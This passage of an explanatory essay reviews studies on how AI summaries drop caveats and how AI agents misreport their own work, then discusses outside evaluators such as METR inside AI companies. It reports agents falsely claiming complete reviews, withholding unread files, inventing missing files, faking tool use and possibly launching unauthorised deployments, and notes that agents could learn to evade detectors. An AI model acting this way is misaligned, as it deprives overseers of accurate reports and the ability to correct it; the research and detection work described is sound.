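Suppose the director asks an AI system to summarize the billing manager's twelve-page report in half a page. The summary could differ from the report in three ways.

| Change | The manager's report | The summary |
|---|---|---|
| Softer tone | "Refunds failed again this week, and the finance team is furious." | "Refunds failed again this week." |
| Omitted fact | "The supplier missed its test date." | Nothing |
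| Lost caveat | "All payment tests passed, but with only ten users at a time." | "All payment tests passed." |

Despite the softer tone, the director still learns that refunds failed, but she never hears of the missed test date. The lost caveat leaves her with a true sentence that she will probably misread, as NASA managers misread slides that kept the conclusion but buried the limits of the tests. Losing a caveat can also make news look worse. If the report says that a two-week delay fits within the schedule, and the summary mentions only the delay, she may worry needlessly.

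### News summaries in three browsers

In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026), Xia, Batorski and colleagues audited the summary features of Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet. They opened 13,777 political articles from 15 American news outlets in each browser and requested a summary of each article, as a reader would, for a total of 41,331 summaries.

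| | Articles with this quality whose summaries had less of it | Articles without it whose summaries had some |
|---|---|---|
| Negativity | 34.8% | 8.8% |
| Anger | 56.1% | 2.3% |
| Fear | 21.2% | 11.7% |

About 49% of the articles were negative, compared with 36% of the summaries. The program that labelled negativity agreed with a human annotator 85% of the time on a small sample, so some of the individual changes are probably labelling errors. But random errors would go in both directions, so they are unlikely to explain the overall fall.

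These figures describe how the texts were worded. The program labelled a text negative if it conveyed emotions such as sadness or anger, insulted someone, or was strongly critical. A summary saying plainly that a company had lost £50m and would close two factories might count as neutral, although it contained all the bad news. The audit did not measure whether summaries dropped negative facts more often than positive ones.

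An overseer can still lose useful information when a summary softens an article's tone. Xia and colleagues point out that journalists' choices of tone and emphasis often convey how urgent or important an event is. If forty summaries all sound equally calm, a minister may have trouble telling which article to read in full.

On average, the source article fully supported 82.8% of the sentences in a summary and contradicted 2.5%. The other 14.7% contained something that the article neither confirmed nor contradicted. Edge's summaries were the most accurate, at 88%, and Chrome's the least, at 77%. This test checks only the sentences in the summary, so a summary could score 100% and still omit the worst fact in the article. Edge also toned down anger the most, in 73% of angry articles, so an accurate summary can still change the original's tone.

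A person checked 90 summaries by hand and found a made-up claim in nine. Misattributed statements and imprecise wording were more common. One article reported that Donald Trump had made few attempts to reconcile with his rival Nikki Haley, but the summary reported that he had made none.

Xia and colleagues also looked at 159 neutral articles whose summaries were more negative in all three browsers. The summaries moved criticism to the front and dropped most of the context that softened it. Similarly, an article with 20 paragraphs covered whether Americans would receive promised "DOGE dividend" cheques from government savings, with calculations and quotations from both sides. Its summaries opened with the claim that the cheques were almost certainly not coming, so an overseer looking for bad news would have found it faster there than in the article.

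### When a summary changes the decision

*When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how summaries affect investment judgements. The study used the sections of 300 quarterly filings in which managers discuss results, and 297 transcripts of earnings calls, in which managers present results and answer questions. All came from large American companies. A language model cut each document to 20 bullet points, less than 5% of its original length.

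1. Another language model read the full document and estimated the chances that it pointed to a share return over the next quarter of below −5% ("bear"), above 5% ("bull") or in between ("neutral").
2. It did this three times, and the label with the highest average probability counted as its decision.
3. It then did the same with only the summary.

The flip rate is the share of documents for which a model's decision after reading a summary differed from its decision after reading the full document. With an ordinary summary, the flip rate was 31.5% for filings and 24.9% for earnings calls, averaged over two reading models. A language model may give different answers to the same text, so the researchers also measured how often the decision changed when the model reread the full document. That happened for 7.0% of filings and 5.7% of calls.

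In a smaller test, allowing up to 40 bullet points did not bring the flip rate close to the rereading rate, so the 20-point limit does not fully explain the gap.

The readers in this study were models, but a human analyst might know the company well enough to notice that something was missing. Lee and colleagues call for tests against human judgement. The results apply more directly to automated systems in which one model writes a summary and another acts on it.

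### Putting the caveats back

To find out what the summaries had left out, Lee and colleagues split each filing into single facts and sorted them by role. Headline facts carried the main investment signal, such as a rise in sales. Context facts changed how a headline fact should be read, for example by comparing it with last year's figure or attributing it to a one-off order. The rest was boilerplate. Context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in the summaries.

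They then took the summaries that had changed the decision, added the missing context facts, and had the model read them again. For filings, this restored the original decision in 37% of cases. Adding the same number of boilerplate or random facts restored it in only 16–19%, so the extra text alone does not explain the recovery. The difference was smaller for earnings calls, at 33% compared with 19–27%, probably because the transcripts were shorter and their summaries had kept more of the context.

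By this measure, missing context accounts for about one in five of the changed decisions on filings. Nearly two thirds of those decisions stayed changed after the context was restored. Some would have changed on rereading anyway, and others may depend on which headline facts the summary kept.

### Science summaries that claim too much

Research summaries lose qualifications too. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original abstracts and articles, looking for conclusions broader than those in the source. For example, a study's finding that a drug reduced pain in most of its patients might become a claim that the drug reduces pain, or that doctors should prescribe it.

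For three of the models, the share of texts with such broad conclusions was 26 to 73 percentage points higher among summaries than among originals, depending on the model, text and instructions. Claude models stayed much closer to the source. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so current models' rates may be quite different.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with human ones, which is rare in this research. For 100 medical articles, they collected summaries that experts had written for a medical digest. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts', and the experts' summaries did not differ clearly from the articles themselves. So a summary can keep the limits of a finding, at least when a specialist writes it.

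Broad conclusions can be correct, and Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the evidence justified them. Such conclusions can also make a drug look worse, as when a summary turns "caused bleeding in some patients" into "causes bleeding".

### Which way the summaries lean

Summaries would shield an overseer from bad news only if they erred on the favourable side more often than the unfavourable side. The flip rate can't show whether they do, because it counts changes in both directions. Lee and colleagues also looked at direction, and found that some summarising models pushed decisions towards "bull" and others towards "bear".

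The choice of summarising model affected the decision drawn from one earnings call at the defence company Lockheed Martin. Managers said the opportunity from Golden Dome, a planned American missile defence system, was too uncertain to quantify, and warned that they couldn't rule out further problems on older programmes. One model's summary described Golden Dome and munitions as the main new upside and left out the warning, and the decision of the model reading it went from neutral to "bull". Another model's summary kept both the uncertainty and the warning, and the decision stayed neutral.

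Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) found in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* that summaries of product reviews and news interviews changed the overall sentiment in 26% of cases. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, gives enough detail to add up the sentiment changes in each direction for four older or smaller models.

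| Summarising model | Reviews: more favourable | Reviews: less favourable | Interviews: more favourable | Interviews: less favourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.9% | 8.1% | 14.2% | 10.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.5% | 8.0% | 11.6% | 10.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.6% | 7.3% | 12.0% | 10.1% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 10.7% | 23.8% | 16.4% | 9.8% |

Summaries of the interviews were slightly too favourable, while those of the reviews were balanced or, with Phi-3 Mini, much too unfavourable. The most common change was from positive to neutral in the reviews and from negative to neutral in the interviews. The models seem to have made both positive and negative material more neutral. That would be a problem for a director comparing projects, because the difference between a troubled project and a successful one would look smaller than it is.

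The news audit therefore best supports the idea that AI summaries hide bad news, but its evidence concerns only tone. The studies of filings and science papers support the narrower claim that summaries leave out qualifications, an omission that can hide good news as easily as bad. A direct test would list the good and bad facts in each document and count how many of each the summary kept. Lee and colleagues came close, but they sorted facts by role, not by whether they were good or bad.

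Some evidence suggests that substantial criticism survives summarisation. Xia and colleagues found that summaries neutralised 41% of articles favourable to Republicans but only 23% of articles hostile to them. After reading a small sample, they suggested that praise often lay in the framing, which is easy to remove, while hostile articles tended to make specific criticisms that a summary had to include. But favourable and hostile articles about Democrats became neutral at about the same rate.

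### Human readers

Alessa and colleagues also had 70 participants read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or AI summaries of them, according to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the original reviews. The difference is 32 percentage points, though the university describes it as customers being "32% more likely" to buy.

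The researchers chose summaries that had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. The experiment therefore shows that people decide differently when a summary removes criticism, but not how often this happens. In the earlier version of the paper, each of the four models made such a change in about 4% of its review summaries. If each of those raised the chance of a purchase by 32 percentage points, the average effect over all reviews would be little more than one percentage point, and summaries that erred the other way would reduce it further. Two other models, added later, changed the sentiment of reviews more often, so the effect could be larger. In their reply to the paper's reviewers, Alessa and colleagues acknowledged that it remains unknown how often behaviour would change in practice.

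None of these studies tested managers or officials. A manager who knows a project may spot a missing caveat that a shopper would not. But she is also likely to ask for a summary because she has no time to read the document, whereas a shopper can read a review in a minute.

### Asking for caveats and comparing summaries

The simplest remedy is to ask for a better summary, and the results depend on the request. ChatGPT-4o did worse when Peters and Chin-Yee told it to avoid inaccuracies. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion, compared with 65 of the summaries written after a plain request and 80 of those written after the request for accuracy. Alessa and colleagues told Llama 3 8B to be an unbiased summariser, but this barely changed how often it altered the sentiment of the text.

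Lee and colleagues gave the model more specific instructions, asking it to keep the comparisons, caveats and offsetting evidence that a reader would need to interpret each point. They also tried two ways of using two models. In one, they merged two ordinary summaries. In the other, each model wrote a summary with the new instructions, and where the two summaries disagreed, another model searched the original document and chose the one that the document better supported.

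| What the reading model received | Flip rate, filings | Flip rate, earnings calls |
|---|---|---|
| The full document again | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| An ordinary summary | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| Two ordinary summaries merged into one | 25.6% | 21.7% |
| A summary written to keep context | 21.2% | 22.1% |
| The better of two such summaries, checked against the document | 19.5% | 19.9% |

Asking for context clearly helped with filings, but the improvement for earnings calls was small and could be chance. The instructions also required the model to preserve the document's overall investment direction, so the caveats may not account for all of the improvement. Checking two summaries against the source reduced flips slightly further, though this could also be chance. Even then, the flip rate was about three times what rereading alone would produce.

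Lee and colleagues also tried the checked summaries in a commercial system that forecasts share returns. The system's forecasts matched actual returns better with the checked summaries than with the full documents, but ordinary summaries made the forecasts worse. The researchers report only relative changes, so it is hard to tell how much the improvement was worth to an investor.

### When everyone uses the same model

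AI summaries that omit bad news a quarter of the time are more dangerous when all overseers read the same one. Suppose a billing report discloses a problem with refunds, and ten board members each read a summary that has a one-in-four chance of omitting it. If the omissions are independent, the chance that nobody learns of the problem and can raise it at the meeting is about one in a million. If all ten read the same summary, the chance is one in four. An average of 2.5 members miss the problem in either case, so the average error rate doesn't reveal the difference.

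Using different models helps less than this suggests. In all three browsers, the same 159 neutral articles became more negative when summarised. If each browser had made this change independently in 8.8% of the roughly 7,000 neutral articles, only about five articles would have changed in all three. Some articles are probably easy to summarise too harshly, whichever model does it, and the labelling program may have made the same mistake on all three summaries. Agreement between summaries is therefore weaker evidence than it appears. The method of comparing two summaries has the same weakness, because the checking model has no disagreement to investigate when both summaries omit a warning.

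If one model were heavily used, companies could also test draft filings on it, moving or rewording a warning until the summary omitted it. Moving the warning might be enough, since Alessa and colleagues found that about 10% of summaries reflected the first third of a text noticeably more than the middle. Their study doesn't show that anyone exploits this, but a manager who wanted to hide a problem would have good reason to put it in the middle of a filing.

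### The five questions

| | Browser summary of a news article | AI summary of a company filing |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the source? | The reader, by choosing a browser | The investor or her firm |
| Who pays it? | The browser's maker | The investor or her firm |
| What may it see? | The web page | The filing, which the company wrote |
| Who controls what it publishes? | The browser's maker | Whoever supplies the model and writes its instructions |
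| Does anyone check it? | Researchers now and then, and any reader who opens the article | Any investor who reads the filing |

An investor's AI summariser is more independent than a rating agency paid by the issuer, because the company that wrote the filing doesn't choose or pay for the summariser. But the summariser works only from what the company decided to disclose, so even a perfect summary can't include bad news that the company withheld.

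An overseer with an AI summary also has the original document, which the director usually lacks. She can check the summaries by reading a few randomly chosen documents in full. If a quarter of the summaries would lead her to a different decision than the full document would, reading five documents gives her a 76% chance of finding at least one such summary.

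## AI agents' reports on their own work

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as commands that open files or run tests. It picks a step, uses a tool to carry it out, reads the result and picks the next step. Suppose the director asks an agent to review the billing system's code for security faults. An hour and several hundred steps later, it gives her a page on what it checked and what it found. Unlike the AI summary of a filing, this page describes the agent's own work.

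The software logs every step an AI agent takes, but a user who delegated a review because she had no time for it may not have time to read the log either. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out that users must either rely on the agent's report or inspect a log that is cumbersome to read. They asked 73 experienced users to rate different kinds of failure, and users generally expected the most serious kinds to be the hardest to notice. Users rated false accounts of what the agent had done as both serious and hard to notice. Such accounts made up 10.3% of the 6,623 failures that Mittal and colleagues identified in Reddit posts, but people post about what annoys them, so this figure doesn't show how often agents give false accounts.

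### Did the agent open the files?

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents are truthful about how much they have read. Their test, OverclaimBench, has five review tasks with faults planted in the files.

| Task | Files to review | Planted faults |
|---|---|---|
| Audit the security of a billing service | 100 | 4 |
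| Review the security of a company's computing infrastructure | 100 | 1 |
| Decide whether a payments service is ready for release | 221 | 4 |
| Check a collection of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 |
| Plan a software team's next few weeks from its backlog | 519 | 3 |

Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, but Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code, which left 1,140 runs. The instructions were neutral and asked the agent to state how it had scoped its review. Each of the eight proprietary models could handle all of a task's files at once, so input limits don't explain why those models skipped files.

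Smyth and colleagues measured coverage by listing the lines that occurred in only one file and searching the log for them. A file counted as opened if at least one of its unique lines had reached the agent. This test is lenient, since 17.8% of the runs that opened every file received less than half of the lines. Another AI model then compared each incomplete run's report with the list of unopened files.

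| What happened | Runs | Share of runs | Planted faults missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent opened every file | 366 | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| It left files unopened and admitted it | 152 | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| It left files unopened and didn't mention it | 213 | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| It left files unopened and claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Agents left files unopened in 67.9% of runs, and their reports were misleading in 80.4% of those incomplete runs. They made an explicit false claim in 52.8% of the incomplete runs and didn't mention the unopened files in 27.5%.

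AI agents' reports on their own work can mislead by fabrication or by withholding. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 fabricated when it opened one of 240 proofs and reported that it had read all 240 in full. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra withheld information when it wrote, truthfully, that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a payments service but didn't mention that it had left 85 of them unread.

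The models misled in different ways. Claude Opus 5 never left a gap unmentioned, but it made a false claim in 36 of its 61 incomplete reviews. Grok 4.6 made a false claim in only 8 of its 82 and left a gap unmentioned in 54. An overseer who checked only for false statements would rate Grok 4.6 the most honest of the twelve models, though it misled in a larger share of its incomplete reviews than Opus 5 did.

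A report that mentions no unread files gives the director very little evidence that her review is complete. The agent admitted a gap in 152 runs. It had opened every file in 366 of the other 988, so the chance that her review is complete is 37%, up from 32% before she read the report.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted faults at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed faults at an even higher rate, partly because many of them were checking the proofs, where the faults were hard to spot, but they had warned the user. The mix of tasks may also have affected the 1.8 figure, so it doesn't isolate the effect of skipping files.

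Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because agents did not reliably overclaim on simpler ones, and refined the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus. The rates therefore describe long, tedious reviews and may not apply to other work. The AI judge gave the same verdict all eight times on 91% of the incomplete runs, so it was consistent, but it could still have been wrong. The count of unopened files doesn't depend on the judge.

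### When agents delegate to other agents

An agent can often hand parts of a job to subagents, which report back to it. This puts another layer of reporting between the director and the facts. In a separate experiment with six models, Smyth and colleagues prohibited subagents in 600 runs and required them in another 600.

| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files opened | 86.9% | 97.3% |
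| Planted faults reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Runs with unopened files | 342 | 195 |
| Share of those runs that were misleading | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reports in all 600 runs | 276 | 183 |

Smyth and colleagues conclude that subagents increase coverage but do not improve honesty. With subagents, the share of incomplete reviews that misled rose in the Claude models and stayed above 90% in the GPT models. But an overseer doesn't know which reviews are incomplete, so the total number of misleading reviews matters more to her, and it fell by a third. When the agent admitted no gap, the chance that it had opened every file was 48% without subagents and 69% with them.

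The experiment counted material as read even if only a subagent had read it, so it didn't measure what was lost when subagents reported to the main agent. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's acknowledgement that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". Claude Fable 5 did better in one review of the payments service. It used six subagents to read all 221 files and then, by its own account, checked every serious finding against the code. It reported all four planted faults.

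### Reports from real programming work

OverclaimBench uses invented tasks, whereas Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied conversations that software developers had with coding agents and agreed to share. They took one report from each of 435 sessions and compared its claims with the log of the work that preceded it. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%) and two or more in 100. A claim counted as unfaithful if the log contradicted it or it went beyond what the log could support, so some of these claims may have been true.

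Yang and colleagues used a different sample to find out what kinds of unfaithful claims agents make: 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then conceded or corrected. The most common kind was overstated success, at 69.3%. The others were misreported observations (13.3%), faulty technical explanations (12.4%) and evidence credited to the wrong file, version or source (8.3%). A few claims fit more than one category.

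In one session, a user told an AI agent that database tables were missing. The agent added code to create them and assured him they would now exist. When he restarted the server, he got the same errors, because the new code discarded every instruction it was supposed to run. The agent had done some work, which made its report more believable.

Overstated success is probably overrepresented in this sample, because users soon notice a fix that doesn't work but may never notice a wrong explanation of why one does. Clearing up a disputed claim took a median of three further messages from the user and 5.6 minutes of recorded activity by the agent. The averages were 4.3 messages and 12.7 minutes. The recorded time excludes the pauses in which the user read and thought.

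### Obstacles the agent didn't mention

The OverclaimBench tasks were long but possible. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave agents tasks they couldn't complete as asked, to see whether the agents would admit it. They tested 11 models from 2025 or earlier on 200 tasks in fields such as medicine and law. The averages below are calculated from each model's rate.

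| Obstacle | How the agent concealed it | Average rate | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool for reading the file was broken | Didn't report the failure | 62.5% | 27.5% and 97.5% |
| The file didn't contain the answer | Answered anyway | 76.4% | 55.0% and 90.0% |
| The file was unreadable, but a similar one lay beside it | Used the other file without saying so | 53.6% | 2.5% and 90.0% |
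| There was no tool for downloading the file | Didn't report the failure | 72.0% | 30.0% and 97.5% |
| The file to download didn't exist | Didn't report the failure | 58.4% | 0% and 82.5% |

Some agents invented the file they were supposed to download and didn't disclose that it was made up. They did so in about 22% of cases when they lacked a download tool and about 45% when the file didn't exist. GPT-5 also wrote substitute files, but when the real file didn't exist, it always labelled them as synthetic. Guo and colleagues think this is probably because OpenAI trained it specifically against deception.

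The wording of the request made a large difference. When Guo and colleagues also told three of the models not to guess and to report any problem, concealment fell from 64% to 25% in one, from 78% to 30% in another and from 83% to 50% in the third. They call these reductions limited, but roughly halving concealment with a sentence or two seems worthwhile. Dropping the requirement to answer in a fixed format, such as multiple choice, also reduced concealment by 22 to 40 percentage points. A director who gives an agent a form to fill in should therefore include a box for reporting problems, such as a file the agent couldn't open.

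### Trained habit, carelessness or deceit

The errors in an AI agent's reports make its work look better than it was, as a billing manager's do, even though the agent has no job to lose. Guo and colleagues explicitly compare agents to human subordinates. A likely reason for the similarity is that both learn from people who can't see all of their work.

Developers train agents partly by having them attempt tasks, scoring the results and adjusting the model towards whatever scored well. Suppose a scorer who reads only the final report gives 1 point for a review that looks complete, half a point for one with an admitted gap, and nothing if he catches a false claim. An agent that has read half the files scores better on average by claiming to have read them all if the scorer catches fewer than half of such claims. The yes-man Prendergast described had much the same problem, since his pay depended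 on the opinion of a supervisor who couldn't observe the truth.

According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI blamed this kind of scoring for false claims by o3, an earlier model. OpenAI then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still misled in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. Perhaps they learned to admit when a task was impossible, but not when they had left a possible one unfinished.

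Agents may also lose track of what they have done. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model one of the faulty proofs by itself, it sometimes restated the wrong step correctly and then certified that it had checked every line. It may have recognised a familiar argument without comparing it with the text.

But carelessness can't easily explain the whole pattern. An agent that had lost count should mostly make false claims of completion when it had nearly finished. In OverclaimBench, agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. A careless agent should also sometimes report less work than it did. Smyth and colleagues didn't look for such understatement, so their figures can't show how its frequency compares with that of overstatement.

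*DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test because it kept the facts of each task the same and changed only the circumstances. Nine models attempted 1,532 tasks in two versions, one neutral and one with an inducement such as a reward, a threat, weak checking or a conflicting goal.

| Type of task | Misleading behaviour, neutral version | With an inducement |
|---|---|---|
| Using tools and reporting the results | 10% | 51% |
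| Programming | 10% | 37% |
| Long tasks with several stages | 31% | 87% |

Forgetfulness shouldn't increase fivefold because a prompt mentions a reward. The rates were lowest in programming, where anyone can test whether the code works, which suggests that the chance of being checked also matters. However, some of the inducements read almost like orders. In one example, a department required the agent to preserve its original conclusion without reopening the review, so an agent that did this may only have been following instructions.

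In the tasks that involved tools, rewards had the largest effect on eight of the nine models, while threats had the smallest effect on seven. Unlike Chinese officials under Mao, who had good reason to fear punishment, the agents had nothing to gain or lose, yet the mention of a benefit was enough to change what they reported.

These studies don't prove that agents intend to deceive. One agent in the study by Guo and colleagues searched for the dose of a drug, logged that it had found none and then gave a specific dose anyway. The log shows that the agent had evidence that its search had failed, but not whether it meant to mislead anyone. Guo and colleagues use the word "deception", but they define a report as deceptive if it makes the work look more successful than it was. The studies are therefore good evidence that carelessness isn't the only explanation, but they can't distinguish a habit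 learned in training from deliberate deceit, and training could also have produced both.

### A record the overseer can check

An agent's software usually keeps a complete record of what the agent read and whom it asked. The director has no such record for the billing manager, and hardly any other overseer has had one. She could have a simple program compare the files she asked the agent to review with those it opened. In every misleading OverclaimBench run, this check would have revealed the unopened files without anyone needing to understand the code.

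Such a program can't tell her whether the agent understood what it read. Even agents that opened every file missed about a third of the planted faults. She could plant a few faults herself as back-checks, but she would have to remember to remove them afterwards. One participant in the study by Mittal and colleagues had stopped trusting the agent's summaries and always looked at the code changes themselves, but this takes up some of the time that delegation was supposed to save.

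Another AI model can do more of the reading. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. FaithDetector receives a report and the log of the work that preceded it, picks out the claims it can check, and compares each with the log. It looks for the four kinds of unfaithful claim they had identified, and gives its evidence and reasons. They tested it on 2,356 claims in 409 of the reports they had already checked themselves. For comparison, they asked GPT-6 Astra simply whether it could find any unfaithful claims. The counts in the table follow from the published rates.

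| | FaithDetector | Plain request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught, out of 484 | 421 (87%) | 289 (60%) |
| False alarms, out of 1,872 faithful claims | 42 | 78 |
| Combined score (macro-F1) | 93.06% | 80.42% |

The combined score reflects both missed claims and false alarms. It measures agreement with the researchers' own judgements, and Yang and colleagues warn that the detector may make the same mistakes they did. They also excluded claims they couldn't settle, which may have been the hardest ones. In one false alarm, the detector flagged a claim because nobody had confirmed that a file existed, although an installation program normally creates that file.

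Because the detector checks the claims in a report, it would probably miss many omissions. GPT-5.6-terra's sentence about the 221 modules was accurate, and only a comparison with the user's request would reveal that 85 were unread. Yang and colleagues also warn that agents trained to satisfy an imperfect detector might learn to evade it.

An agent may also falsify the record of its work. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, into agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool use. The log should therefore come from software that the agent can't alter, just as a billing manager shouldn't be able to switch off the counter of failed payments.

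### The five questions

| | Agent's report on its own work | Separate detector |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the source? | The user or her employer | The user or her employer, who can pick a different company's model |
| Who pays it? | The user or her employer | The same |
| What may it see? | Everything it has permission to open, though it may not open it | The report and the log, but nothing the agent never looked at |
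| Who controls what it publishes? | The agent writes the report, within limits set by its developer | Whoever runs the detector |
| Does anyone check it? | Often nobody, until a claim turns out to be wrong | Researchers, on a sample of reports |

An agent that reports on its own work isn't an independent evaluator. In Gujarat, auditors reported more truthfully when the factories they audited no longer chose or paid them. An agent's user already chooses and pays for it, but she had no say in how the developer scored its reports during training, or in whether anyone checked them against the agent's log.

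## Outside evaluators inside AI companies

Unlike a user who can ask for the log of her own agent, governments and the public usually can't ask for the logs of models that AI companies train and use internally. The companies decide what to disclose about how a model behaved in training, what work it does for their staff, and how quickly its successors are improving. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), details about the technology and its risks have come mainly from the companies, and the Trump administration has encouraged them to police themselves.

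Outsiders can test the products on sale, but these don't include the newest models. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that when METR, a Berkeley nonprofit, examined Anthropic's records in autumn 2026, it saw test scores for three internal models better than any the public had used. Bad news about such a model might be that it misbehaved in training, that a safeguard has a flaw, or that progress is faster than the company has said.

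An embedded evaluator is an outside evaluator who works inside a company with access to some or all of its internal systems and staff. Few organisations can do this work. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes Anthropic's list of requirements, which begins with the expertise to notice when a test has failed, for example because a model is only pretending to behave. Evaluators also need economic and operational independence, enough access, and the freedom to publish. METR takes part in every arrangement described here, so the public now relies heavily on one evaluator's judgement as well as on the companies.

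METR has said that its early work on GPT-4 and Claude was not an audit, because it was bound by confidentiality agreements and lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation. Some later arrangements required it to submit reports to the companies for approval. By May 2026 it could publish criticism. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research, and concluded that the company's February risk report didn't adequately support it. This was a judgement about the argument, so the risk could still have been low.

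### A pilot that companies could leave silently

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, covers AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The companies also supplied non-public information about how they used and monitored their models. METR first wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public report after the companies had approved which non-public facts it could disclose.

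The companies had no right to approve the public report. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments. METR's conclusion was unfavourable to the companies: agents inside them could plausibly start small deployments nobody had authorised.

METR also describes the pilot's weaknesses, including that any company could withdraw silently, for any reason, until it had approved the use of its non-public information. If six companies had joined and two had left after reading their private reports, the public report would have named only the other four, and readers couldn't have known that anyone had left. In Dye's model, a manager can hide a bad certificate because outsiders can't tell whether he has one. A company that leaves silently is even better protected, because outsiders don't know that it joined. METR could remove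 this protection by announcing the participants on the first day.

The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it acknowledges was subjective. The companies removed some interesting details without any note in the text.

METR depends on good working relationships with the companies, and acknowledges that this affected the design of the pilot and smaller decisions, such as which redactions to contest. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

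Leaving out weak claims is good practice if the evaluator treats favourable and critical claims the same way. Suppose METR had ten weak claims in a company's favour and ten against it, and published all ten favourable claims but only five critical ones. Each published claim might be defensible, but readers would see twice as much praise as criticism. METR stands by its conclusions, and nothing shows that its omissions were this uneven. But it took no payment from the companies, so its admission shows that an unpaid evaluator can also have a reason to be gentle.

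### Anthropic's three tiers

In September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised embedded evaluators "employee-like access" to his company's systems. Reuters then reported that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic later became more open.

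Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. It has three tiers of evaluator.

| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can publicly challenge |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 |

METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. Six of its staff received company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's employees can talk to them as they would to colleagues working on the same risks, except about customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks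 a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights afterwards. This gives SecureBio a reason to please the company that will decide whether to move it up, though it may also be a sensible way to build trust. A better test of the tiers will be whether Anthropic moves an evaluator up after it publishes a harsh review.

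Anthropic compared its scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. But bank examiners work for the regulator, and the bank cannot choose or remove them. Experts cited by CNA raise the same concern about independence, because Anthropic and OpenAI decide who reviews them. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and that evaluators disclose any redactions or limits on their access.

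### What Anthropic removed from METR's November report

On 5 November METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said this work had begun well before the embedded evaluations and was separate from them. The study's terms let Anthropic redact any non-public information, while the terms of the embedded evaluations limited redactions to narrow categories.

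METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's highest-level conclusions about risk. METR was free to publish the conclusions themselves. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It found some redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing their contents.

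The blogger Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's account of the process at length. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, from which the public version was cut. Anthropic redacted even the detailed description of the data METR had seen, so METR published a summary of it. METR had seen:

- test scores for internal models and sample tasks;
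- historical data on the efficiency of training methods;
- figures for computing power, staff numbers and spending on AI agents;
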